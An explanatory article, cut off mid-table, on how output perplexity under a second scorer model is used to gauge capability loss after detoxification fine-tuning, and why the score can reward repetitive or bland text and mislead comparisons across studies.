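# Measuring the Side Effects of Safety Fine-Tuning Through Another Model's Perplexity

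## What does the score measure, and how is it computed?

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

A model trained on web pages also learns to produce the insults and threats they contain. Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes such output rarer. Much of the research deals with toxic text and is called detoxification. For example, in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used 24,576 English prompts, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation (the text that follows the prompt), to train several multilingual models to favour the non-toxic one.

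Safety fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for grammar, facts and reasoning, so it may damage those too. Capability loss means any decline in what the model can do, apart from the harmful behaviour. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) write in *UniDetox* that detoxification methods often involve a trade-off between lower toxicity and performance, and that the best balance varies by model.

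Researchers can test for capability loss with exams and human raters, but a simpler check needs only a second language model that has not undergone the safety training. This model, the scorer, assigns a probability to every token in the outputs of the base model (before safety training) and the tuned model (after it). If the outputs are about as predictable after tuning as before, researchers often conclude that the tuning did little harm.

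### From token probabilities to perplexity

Take a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that a model assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood of that token is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. It is zero for a token that was certain to come, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

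$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose a continuation has four tokens, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. They add up to 4.85, the average is 1.21, and the exponential of 1.21 gives a perplexity of about 3.4. The perplexity would be the same if the scorer had split its probability equally among 3.4 tokens at each step.

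If the third probability falls to 0.01 and the others stay the same, the third term becomes 4.61, the average becomes 1.84 and the perplexity rises to about 6.3. One unexpected token in four has nearly doubled the score. In a 20-token continuation, the same drop would raise perplexity by only 13%.

Cross-entropy is the general quantity behind these averages. If texts $X$ come from a source $A$ and a model $B$ supplies the probabilities, then

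$$H(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim A}\left[-\log B(X)\right]$$

is the average negative log-likelihood of a whole text from $A$ under $B$. For texts of $L$ tokens, $\exp(H(A,B)/L)$ is the perplexity. Developers train language models to make this quantity small on the training text, which is why Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, uses the word "loss" for the average negative log-likelihood per token.

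### The usual procedure

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a protocol that many later studies follow. The paper's method steers GPT-2 Large away from toxic text during generation without changing its parameters, but the measurement works the same way for a fine-tuned model.

1. Choose the prompts. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Other studies want prompts that provoke toxic text. Li and colleagues used RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 such prompts, in 17 languages.

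2. Generate several continuations of each prompt with the base model and with the tuned model. Twenty-five continuations of up to 20 tokens are common, so 10,000 prompts yield 250,000 short texts per model. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, in their case 0.9. A smaller share cuts off more of the unlikely tokens and tends to lower perplexity by itself, so both models need the same setting.

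3. Join each continuation to its prompt and run the scorer over the result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the computation. With $n$ prompt tokens and $m$ continuation tokens, drop the final token, since nothing after it needs predicting, and pass the other $n+m-1$ through the model once. The last $m$ distributions that come out are the predictions for the continuation.

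4. In each of those distributions, look up the token that actually occurs, and average the negative logarithms over the continuation only. The prompt is there as context. Its own tokens are the same for both models, and including them would only dilute the comparison.

5. Combine the scores of all continuations into one number.

6. Compare the number for the tuned model with the number for the base model. *UniDetox* and *DEXPERTS* both mark lower as better in their tables, though *Goodtriever* (2023), another detoxification study, sets a different target: ideally the perplexity stays close to that of the base model.

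Several of these steps involve choices that change the result. In step 5, Liu and colleagues take the mean of the continuations' perplexities, while Li and colleagues take the median because even their base models sometimes produced degenerate text with extreme scores. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes two further options: weighting every token equally, so that longer texts count for more, or weighting every text equally. The two four-token continuations above have perplexities of 3.4 and 6.3. Their plain mean is 4.8, while pooling the tokens before taking the exponential gives 4.6.

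Papers are not always clear about step 3 either. In Lu and colleagues' formula, each token's probability depends only on the earlier tokens of the scored text, but the sentence explaining the formula adds another term, apparently the prompt. The difference matters for a 20-token fragment because its opening words may follow naturally from the prompt but look odd without it.

The scorer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so 20 tokens from the tuned model may become 18 or 23 for the scorer. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing the prompt and the continuation separately can also produce splits that were rare in the model's training data. Their software avoids most of this problem by moving any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the continuation. On its page, the UK institute recommends sending the scorer raw text, without the markers that chat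 systems put around each speaker's turn, because those markers distort the probabilities.

### Two measurements with one name

The procedure above yields output perplexity, also called generative perplexity. Fixed-text perplexity reverses the arrangement: people wrote the text, and the tuned model supplies the probabilities. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set the two side by side. Their subject is diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel, but the algebra holds for any generator. Write $P$ for the source of the human text, $M$ for the tuned model together with its sampling settings, and $R$ for the scorer. The cross-entropies are then

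$$\text{fixed-text:}\quad H(P,M) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$$

$$\text{output:}\quad H(M,R) = H(M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,R)$$

Here $H(P)$ and $H(M)$ are entropies, which measure how varied the texts from each source are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra surprise because the model supplying the probabilities differs from the source of the text.

With fixed text, $H(P)$ is the same before and after tuning, so perplexity rises only if the model predicts that text less well. In output perplexity, both terms depend on the tuned model. It may rise because the text fits the scorer's predictions badly or because the text is more varied, and the sum does not show which.

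| | Who wrote the text | Who scores it | What a rise after tuning may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | The base or tuned model | The scorer, the same both times | Broken sentences, but also more varied wording or a less common subject |
| Fixed-text perplexity | People, for example Wikipedia's authors | The base or tuned model itself | Worse prediction of ordinary text; on toxic text, the intended effect |

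The case in the last entry can occur in practice. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method that dampens the neurons most active on toxic text. The method barely changed the models' perplexity on Wikipedia and raised it steeply on toxic comments, as one would hope.

Papers usually call both quantities "perplexity" or "PPL". *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports both in the same table as measures of general usefulness, with column headings that distinguish them. One is the altered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the other is the perplexity of the altered model's own output, as scored by Mistral-7B.

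Other papers use the same terms for different measurements. In *From One to Many* (2024), "fluency" means the perplexity of a model's outputs, as scored by the multilingual model mGPT. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024), it means a detoxified model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. *IRepair* (2025) introduces perplexity as a measure of generation quality but computes it on a test corpus rather than on text the model generated. Comparing such papers therefore requires checking where the scored text came from and which model assigned the probabilities.

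### Fluency, quality and capability

Researchers use output perplexity as evidence that the tuned model's sentences are fluent, that its text is good, and that it has kept its abilities. Each of these inferences requires an assumption that isn't part of the perplexity formula.

Fluency, the most modest of them, means that sentences are well formed and read naturally, whatever their content. In *CausalDetox* (2026), which reports human ratings alongside perplexity, annotators scored fluency from 0 to 2 and rated toxicity separately. Under their instructions, "The is situation very bad wrong people do." gets a 0, and a sexist sentence with one word missing gets a 1, based only on its grammar.

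Reading output perplexity as fluency assumes that improbable text is badly formed text. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) states this outright: text that is more probable under GPT-2 is "more fluent and syntactically natural". Linguists have long objected to equating the two. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put the objection into a formula. The probability of a string $s$ depends on the message $m$ behind it and on whether the writer expressed that message grammatically ($g = 1$) or made an error ($g = 0$):

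$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A grammatical sentence gets a lower probability when its message is unusual. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Hu and colleagues point out that a message about several moons is improbable on Earth.

Hu and colleagues then tested the extent of the effect with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. In closely matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled unrelated sentences from five English datasets, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. No version of the score exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average log-probability per token, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity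 does, was among the better versions.

So perplexity gives some information about grammar, especially when the message stays the same. It is poorly suited to judging grammar after detoxification, because the tuning is meant to change the message. The base and tuned models continue the same prompt with sentences about different things, so comparing them is more like the pooled test than the matched one.

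Franca and Tong show that the assumption can fail badly. They wrote a program that prints the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, then repeats the list. The resulting text is not English, yet its output perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text.

Text quality includes relevance to the prompt, coherence, and factual accuracy as well as fluency. Liu and colleagues asked human raters separate questions about which of two continuations was more fluent and which was more topical. Anyone who infers quality from output perplexity has to assume that more predictable text is also more relevant, coherent, and accurate.

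Perplexity can fail to distinguish a fluent falsehood from a true statement. "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1921" is fluent but has the wrong year. Suppose the scorer gives 1921 a probability of 0.01 where it would have given 1919 a probability of 0.125. In a 20-token continuation, as in the earlier calculation, the error raises perplexity by 13%. A true but unfamiliar surname could easily raise it as much. If the scorer gives both years the same probability, the error does not change perplexity. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which discusses how to evaluate systems that transmit meaning rather than exact wording, accepts perplexity as a detector of garbled text but only as a supporting measure, since fluency does not guarantee correct meaning.

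The claim about retained capability requires the strongest assumption, that any ability the model has lost would show up in how it continues these particular prompts. Suppose a tuned model has become bad at arithmetic and answers that 17 times 24 is 418 instead of 408. The loss would not appear, because prompts that open a sentence about a quarrel or a politician never require multiplication. Even if one did, the wrong answer would take up only a token or two in a well-formed sentence, and a scorer that is also weak at arithmetic might assign 418 at least as high a probability as 408.

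Fixed-text perplexity gets closer to capability, because there the tuned model has to do the predicting. It still mixes accuracy with confidence, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show with a simple case. A model chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence $c$, and is right in a share $a$ of cases. Its perplexity on the correct answers is

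$$\exp\left(-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)\right)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that is right only 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a perplexity of about 1.8. The less accurate model has the better score because the formula heavily penalizes confident errors.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that an error can have almost no effect on the average. Their example is copying a string of bits. If a model of a common type can copy a certain pattern correctly and confidently at any length, then for long enough strings there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. They tested this on a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1, using a small model and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the row grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply and the two perplexities moved closer together.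 The Gemma results were noisier but showed the same trend.

Output perplexity and capability can also move in different directions in an actual safety experiment. After Lu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 XL, its output perplexity improved from 17.28 to 15.23, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 32.07% to 30.57%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the 1.5-point drop is weak evidence of damage, but output perplexity did not reflect it.

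## What have safety studies concluded from it?

Safety researchers adopted output perplexity from controlled text generation, which tries to make a language model write on a chosen topic or in a chosen tone. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 by adjusting its internal state at every token towards text that a classifier scored highly. Detoxification was one of the uses they demonstrated. Users can set the strength of the steering, and the researchers wanted to know whether stronger steering made the writing worse. They used the output's perplexity under GPT, a separate model, as an automatic measure of fluency, though they noted that others had questioned this measure for open-ended text. They also asked people to rate fluency.

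### One protocol, many copies

In 2021, Liu and colleagues turned this into the protocol described above, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 short continuations of each. They scored the continuations with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model under test. Their steering method, DExperts, adjusts GPT-2 Large's predictions using two other models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic comments.

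GPT-2 Large had an output perplexity of 25.45 on its own. The largest version of DExperts raised it 27%, to 32.41, and cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 52% to 13%. GeDi, an earlier steering method, cut that share only to 22% and raised perplexity to 60.03. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus cut the share to 36% and raised perplexity to 31.21.

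Liu and colleagues concluded that DExperts was among the most fluent of these methods, and that it avoids toxicity while preserving fluency. The figures support the first claim, which is only a ranking. The second depends on treating a 27% rise in perplexity as no real loss of fluency. The study's human ratings are better evidence for this claim, since raters judged DExperts and plain GPT-2 equally fluent.

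Later papers reused Liu and colleagues' results as well as their protocol. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on its own outputs, sorted by toxicity. They used the same prompts, sampling and scorer, and reprinted the perplexities of 32.41 for DExperts and 60.03 for GeDi. But their table lists plain GPT-2 at 11.31 instead of 25.45. Their own model scored 12.47. They concluded that earlier methods generally sacrifice language quality, while theirs stays about as fluent as GPT-2. The claim about their own model rests on a 10% rise in perplexity, from 11.31 to 12.47. The claim about earlier methods compares reprinted scores such as 32.41 with the new baseline of 11.31. Some step of the computation must have differed between the two papers, so their perplexities aren't comparable.

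Three years later, the same mismatch made Quark appear to halve perplexity rather than raise it. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which presents another steering method, reprints Quark's 12.47 next to a GPT-2 baseline of 25.57. It strikes out the 12.47 in its table and notes that such low scores often mean unnatural repetition. Quark's text was slightly less varied than GPT-2's, but in the original measurement its perplexity was higher than the base model's, and human raters preferred its fluency somewhat more often than they preferred GPT-2's.

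### As low as possible, or close to the base model?

The struck-out numbers reflect a disagreement over what a good score is. *Goodtriever* aims for the base model's perplexity rather than the lowest possible, and treats a lower score as a bad sign if diversity has dropped too. Diversity here usually means Dist-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a prompt's continuations divided by the length of the text. A model that repeats phrases gets a low Dist-n.

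*Goodtriever* retrained the DExperts helper models on its own data and got a perplexity of 23.11 for the detoxified text, against 24.66 for GPT-2 Large. But the detoxified text was also much more repetitive, with Dist-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.66, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that it was more fluent than the original.

Their own method looks up similar passages in two stores of text, one toxic and one non-toxic, and shifts the model's predictions away from the toxic one. Every version reduced toxicity substantially, but perplexity ranged from 15 to 98 depending on the size of the stores. Choosing settings by perplexity alone would have favored the smallest toxic store, which had the lowest scores, between 15 and 19, but also produced the most repetitive text, with a diversity score of about 0.43 compared with about 0.6 for the largest.

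People still describe their results in different ways despite the rule. In *UniDetox*, fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 17.30 to 10.62 and its Dist-2, the proportion of word pairs that are distinct, from 0.41 to 0.27. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell from 10.69 to 7.85 and its Dist-2 from 0.43 to 0.23. *UniDetox* concludes that its method maintains fluency with only a minor effect on diversity. That is a fair description of OPT at the lower learning rate, where Dist-2 was 0.38, but not of Falcon at the higher rate, where Dist-2 fell by almost half.

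### English training and 17 languages

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether their English-only training would also make the models less toxic in other languages. Their training method was direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred, non-toxic continuation $y^+$ and a rejected, toxic one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

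where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the non-toxic continuation gain probability relative to the toxic one, with the base model as the reference point. The constant $\beta$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the training holds the tuned model to the base model. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the loss also falls if both continuations become less likely, provided the toxic one loses more. Nothing in the formula rewards fluent writing directly, which is a good reason to check for it afterwards.

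They tuned six base models and tested them on the RTP-LX prompts, with the usual 25 continuations of 20 tokens. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, and measured perplexity with the multilingual model mT5-XL. For the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained only small added matrices, which made up less than 2% of the parameters.

| Base model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Output perplexity | Rise | Dist-2 |
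|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 | 26% | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 | 37% | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 | 13% | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama2 (7B) | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 | 19% | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama3 (8B) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 | 22% | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 | 16% | 0.781 → 0.660 |

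In every case, toxicity fell sharply and perplexity rose by 13% to 37%. Li and colleagues describe the rise as similar to those in other detoxification studies, including DExperts. This makes the rise normal for the field but doesn't show that it is harmless, because nobody had established from perplexity that the 27% rise in DExperts was harmless.

The rise in perplexity also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five learning rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.00001. Higher rates removed more toxicity and raised perplexity more. The 26% rise in the table comes from the highest rate, so detoxifying mGPT does not always raise perplexity by that much. Li and colleagues suspect that the toxic prompts cause much of the rise, because a toxic continuation fits such a prompt more naturally.

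Diversity fell for four of the six models, most sharply for Aya-23, and rose very slightly for both versions of BLOOM. A loss of variety by itself lowers output perplexity, which makes the perplexity column harder to interpret. Aya-23's modest 16% may therefore understate the mismatch between its output and the scorer's predictions.

*TRACE Back from the Future* reports that DPO lowered GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 25.57 to 21.59 and the entropy of its continuations from 52.06 to 39.52. Over 20 tokens, that fall in entropy alone would lower perplexity to about 14 if the entropy is in natural logarithms, or to about 17 if it is in bits. The actual perplexity was well above both, so the mismatch with the scorer must have grown even though perplexity improved. This calculation is rough because it treats an average of perplexities as if it came from an average of logarithms, but the gap is large.

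### The case for "minimal degeneration"

Li and colleagues plotted the perplexities of mGPT's continuations in each language before and after tuning. The median, the middle half of the values and the plot's whiskers all moved up, but the distributions largely overlapped, and the researchers took this overlap as a sign of "minimal degeneration".

Overlap between the perplexity distributions is weak evidence that the tuning had minimal side effects. Perplexity varies widely across continuations of different prompts, mostly between 10 and 30 in this experiment, so even a consistent shift leaves the two distributions covering much of the same range. If the tuning had ruined one continuation in ten and left the rest unchanged, the distributions would still overlap by at least 90%, but few users would call that damage minimal. Comparing continuations of the same prompt before and after tuning would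 remove some of this variation.

Using the median has a similar weakness. It keeps a few garbled outputs from dominating the result, but a check for damage should detect garbled outputs. If tuning doubled their share from 5% to 10%, the median would hardly move. Because the median describes only the typical continuation, the extreme ones would have to be counted separately. Benchmark tests on BLOOM 7.1B, where accuracy barely changed, support the conclusion more firmly than the plots do.

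### How large a rise counts as damage?

Perplexity is an average per token, so it helps to convert a change back into the probability of a whole continuation. For mGPT the ratio is 23.68 / 18.74, or about 1.26. Over 20 tokens,

$$\left(\frac{23.68}{18.74}\right)^{20} \approx 108$$

so a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 100 times less probable to the scorer than one from the base model. A single token that becomes 100 times less likely produces this rise if the other 19 stay the same. A slight change in every token does so too: the typical probability per token goes from 5.3% to 4.2%.

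A reader might notice the single token as an odd word in an otherwise normal sentence, or miss it if it is an unusual surname. The change spread over all the tokens could come from a slightly less common subject, without any error. For BLOOM 7.1B, whose perplexity rose by 13%, the factor is only about 12, roughly the effect of writing 1921 instead of 1919 in the sentence about the Treaty of Versailles. For BLOOM 1.7B, the factor is about 500.

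None of these factors marks a natural boundary between harmless and harmful, so someone has to choose a threshold. The studies mostly describe acceptable perplexity in qualitative terms. *Goodtriever* says it should be "comparable" to the base model's, and *TRACE Back from the Future* calls a "slight increase" expected because detoxification narrows what the model may write. Neither gives a percentage increase that would count as failure.

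*UniDetox* comes closest to setting a numerical limit on perplexity in advance. To compare its method fairly with three others whose strength is adjustable, the study looked for the settings that removed the most toxicity while keeping perplexity no more than 10% above UniDetox's own highest value. This rule is sensible for comparing methods, but it does not limit damage to the base model. On Falcon-7B, the higher of UniDetox's two perplexities was 31.61, against 10.69 before tuning. The limit was therefore about 35, so another method could have more than tripled the base model's perplexity and still met it.

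Two comparisons in the same study show how much perplexity can change for other reasons. In one, Lu and colleagues put a short safety instruction in front of each prompt without changing the model's parameters, so the model cannot have lost any ability. Perplexity still rose by 20% for OPT-6.7B, 59% for Falcon-7B and 82% for LLaMA2-7B. The instruction may have led the models to write text that looks out of place after the original prompt.

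In the other comparison, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL, without selecting it to counter toxicity. Perplexity fell by 2% for LLaMA2-7B but rose by 24% for OPT-6.7B and 60% for Falcon-7B. Such training may itself do some harm. Still, the range includes every rise that Li and colleagues observed, although the two studies used different scorers and prompts. With a threshold of, say, 20%, two models would have failed for following an instruction, while the repetitive versions of OPT and Falcon, whose perplexity fell, would have passed.

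### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2021 protocol, often with the same models. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) and *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) both describe methods that change GPT-2 Large's internal activations, and test them with 25 continuations of 20 tokens and GPT-2 XL as the scorer. Both papers treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent and coherent text. The first reports that its method produces more fluent and varied text than two others that also work without fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much fluency or variety the model has lost relative to its original state.

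Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, still list GeDi's perplexity as 60.03, the figure from 2021, though the *Goodtriever* team had measured 48.12 on a smaller sample of prompts. They do follow the newer reading of low scores. In their table, they flag methods that combine unusually low perplexity with low diversity, which they interpret as a collapse into a few safe phrases. Their own steering method raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 25.57 to 29.81, a 17% rise that they describe as keeping fluency comparable to the base model.

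Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) say in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* that they closely follow the DExperts set-up, but they changed several parts. They used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and generated three continuations of each instead of 25. They also set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model pick its most likely token almost every time. Text produced this way is very predictable, and GPT-2 Large's perplexity was only 4.13.

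Their method, which adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, raised perplexity to 5.53. They compared methods at similar perplexity. A rival at 5.50 still produced toxic text for 12% of prompts, compared with 0.3% for theirs. This comparison avoids having to decide how much of an increase in perplexity is acceptable, and it is more informative than a ranking alone. However, it assumes that two methods with equal perplexity have done equal damage.

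The table below collects the results for GPT-2 Large. A larger GPT-2 model was the scorer each time.

| Study | Prompts and sampling | Base model | With the study's own method | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10,000 non-toxic, nucleus | 25.45 | 32.41 | 27% |
| *Quark* | The same 10,000, nucleus | 11.31 | 12.47 | 10% |
| *Goodtriever* | 1,000 of these, nucleus | 24.66 | 27.11 | 10% |
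| *TRACE Back from the Future* | 10,000, nucleus | 25.57 | 27.51 | 8% |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199 provocative, temperature 0.1 | 4.13 | 5.53 | 34% |

The base model is the same in every row, yet its perplexity varies by a factor of six. Percentage changes are easier to compare across set-ups than raw scores, but the comparison is still unreliable. When Saglam and Kalogerias ran DExperts in their own set-up, it raised perplexity by about 1% rather than 27%, and it also removed much less toxicity.

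Other recent studies have moved away from the protocol. *DAPI* (2025) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) report fixed-text perplexity on Wikipedia articles instead. *DAPI* calls this measure fluency, but *Projecting Out the Malice* uses "fluency" to mean the entropy of short word sequences, which is a check for repetition. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports the change in perplexity separately for each language and identifies Hindi and Russian as the most affected for one model.

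In *CausalDetox*, the model that generates the text also scores it. If the scoring includes the intervention, then $M$ and $R$ in the earlier formula are the same, the mismatch term is zero, and the score measures only how varied the output is. A model that repeated itself with high confidence would therefore score very well. *CausalDetox* also uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each sentence from 0 to 2, because perplexity alone may miss problems with readability and coherence.

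*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses perplexity under OLMo2-13B throughout, but also questions the measure itself. Among the individual continuations it examined, one of the two with the lowest perplexity consisted of repetitions, and the one with the highest was a well-formed sentence containing an unexpected word.

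## Why does the score favour bland text?

As the earlier formula shows, output perplexity adds the variety of a model's texts to their mismatch with the scorer. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less varied text.

### Entropy and divergence

Let $G$ be a generator, meaning anything that produces text: a base or tuned model with its sampling settings, or a simple program. Let $R$ be the scorer. For texts of $L$ tokens, the logarithm of output perplexity is the average of $-\log R(X)$ over the generator's texts, divided by $L$. Adding and subtracting $\log G(X)$ inside the average gives

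$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim G}\left[-\log G(X)\right] + \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim G}\left[\log\frac{G(X)}{R(X)}\right] = \frac{H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)}{L}$$

The entropy $H(G)$ is zero for a generator that always writes the same text and grows as the generator spreads its probability over more texts. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$ is zero only if the generator and the scorer assign the same probability to every text.

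The divergence rises steeply when a generator writes text to which the scorer assigns low probability, but only a little when it leaves things out. Suppose half of the scorer's text is about football and half about the weather, with equal variety in each. A tuned model matches the scorer except that it never writes about football. Its entropy falls by $\log 2$ and its divergence rises by $\log 2$, so its output perplexity does not change. If football were the more varied subject, the tuned model's output perplexity would improve.

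Perplexity measured on fixed text has a constant entropy term. It would expose this loss, because a model that never writes about football gives football reports a probability near zero.

A generator that always emits the text most probable to the scorer is an extreme case of such narrowing, and it gets the best possible output perplexity. As Franca and Tong point out, this is because an average over texts cannot be better than its best single value. A generator that reproduces the scorer exactly has no divergence from it, but its entropy still raises its perplexity.

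For example, a prompt might have three possible replies, to which the scorer assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People use the replies in the same proportions. One generator samples replies in these proportions, another always gives the most likely reply, and a third does each of these half the time. The table treats each reply as a single unit.

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence | Output perplexity | Fixed-text perplexity |
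|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 1.03 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Half faithful, half first reply | 0.73 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Always the first reply | 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 | Infinite |

Every step towards the single reply improves output perplexity and worsens fixed-text perplexity.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale after safety fine-tuning. Say a tuned model loses 0.3 nats of entropy per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms) and gains 0.2 nats of divergence from the scorer. The logarithm of its perplexity falls by 0.1, which multiplies the perplexity by 0.905. A score of 20 becomes 18.1, an improvement of about 10%, although the model has moved further from the scorer.

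If the divergence stays fixed, a drop in entropy of $\delta$ nats per token divides perplexity by $e^{\delta}$, so a drop of 0.3 nats lowers perplexity by 26%. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) compared three diffusion language models at several temperatures and found that changes of 0.1 or less in temperature were enough to reverse their ranking. Detoxification studies normally use the same temperature for the base and tuned models, but tuning can itself concentrate probability on fewer tokens, much as a lower temperature would.

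### Very probable text is rarely the best text

The problem with extremely predictable text was known before the detoxification studies adopted the score. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of choosing tokens as GPT-2 Large continued the openings of web documents. Beam search keeps a set of the most probable partial texts and extends them. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the model's full probabilities had the opposite fault and produced incoherent text.

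Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large, which made it less predictable than text from beam search but more predictable than text from full sampling. Nucleus sampling came closest to human text, at 13.13. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, so a score well below it is a warning sign.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to judge 100 sentences that covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. Samples were 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Among their examples, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 reads like ordinary sports reporting, while one at −14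 mostly copies the prompt. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) describes the same mismatch between probability and quality as a paradox.

These ratings are also the best evidence for output perplexity. Over most of the range, people preferred more probable text, and in a check on one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples lay beyond the turning point. The trap is therefore rare for a base model with ordinary sampling. It matters more when something makes the outputs more predictable. In Saglam and Kalogerias's experiment at temperature 0.1, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 4.13 even before detoxification. That is well below 7, though the comparison is rough because the scorers differ.

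Ratings of single sentences also miss blandness that comes from repetition. Zhang and colleagues note that "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in most conversations, but a chatbot that gives it at every turn is useless. Each reply on its own would get an acceptable rating and a low perplexity.

### Nonsense with a good score

Franca and Tong tested whether a generator could get a good score without producing language at all. They wrote four programs that need no training and use only token and phrase counts from a corpus:

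- Top-k IID draws each token independently from the k most common ones, according to their frequency.
- Mirror-k draws half a text independently from the k most common tokens and then copies that half.
- Periodic-k is the repeating word list from the first section, with k tokens in the list.
- Phrase bank-m joins five-token phrases that it picks at random from the m most frequent.

They compared the programs against twelve trained generators, eleven of them diffusion models, using GPT-2 Large to score texts of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the four programs, three of the diffusion models (Plaid, CoBit-M and MDLM) and real web text.

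| Source | Output perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
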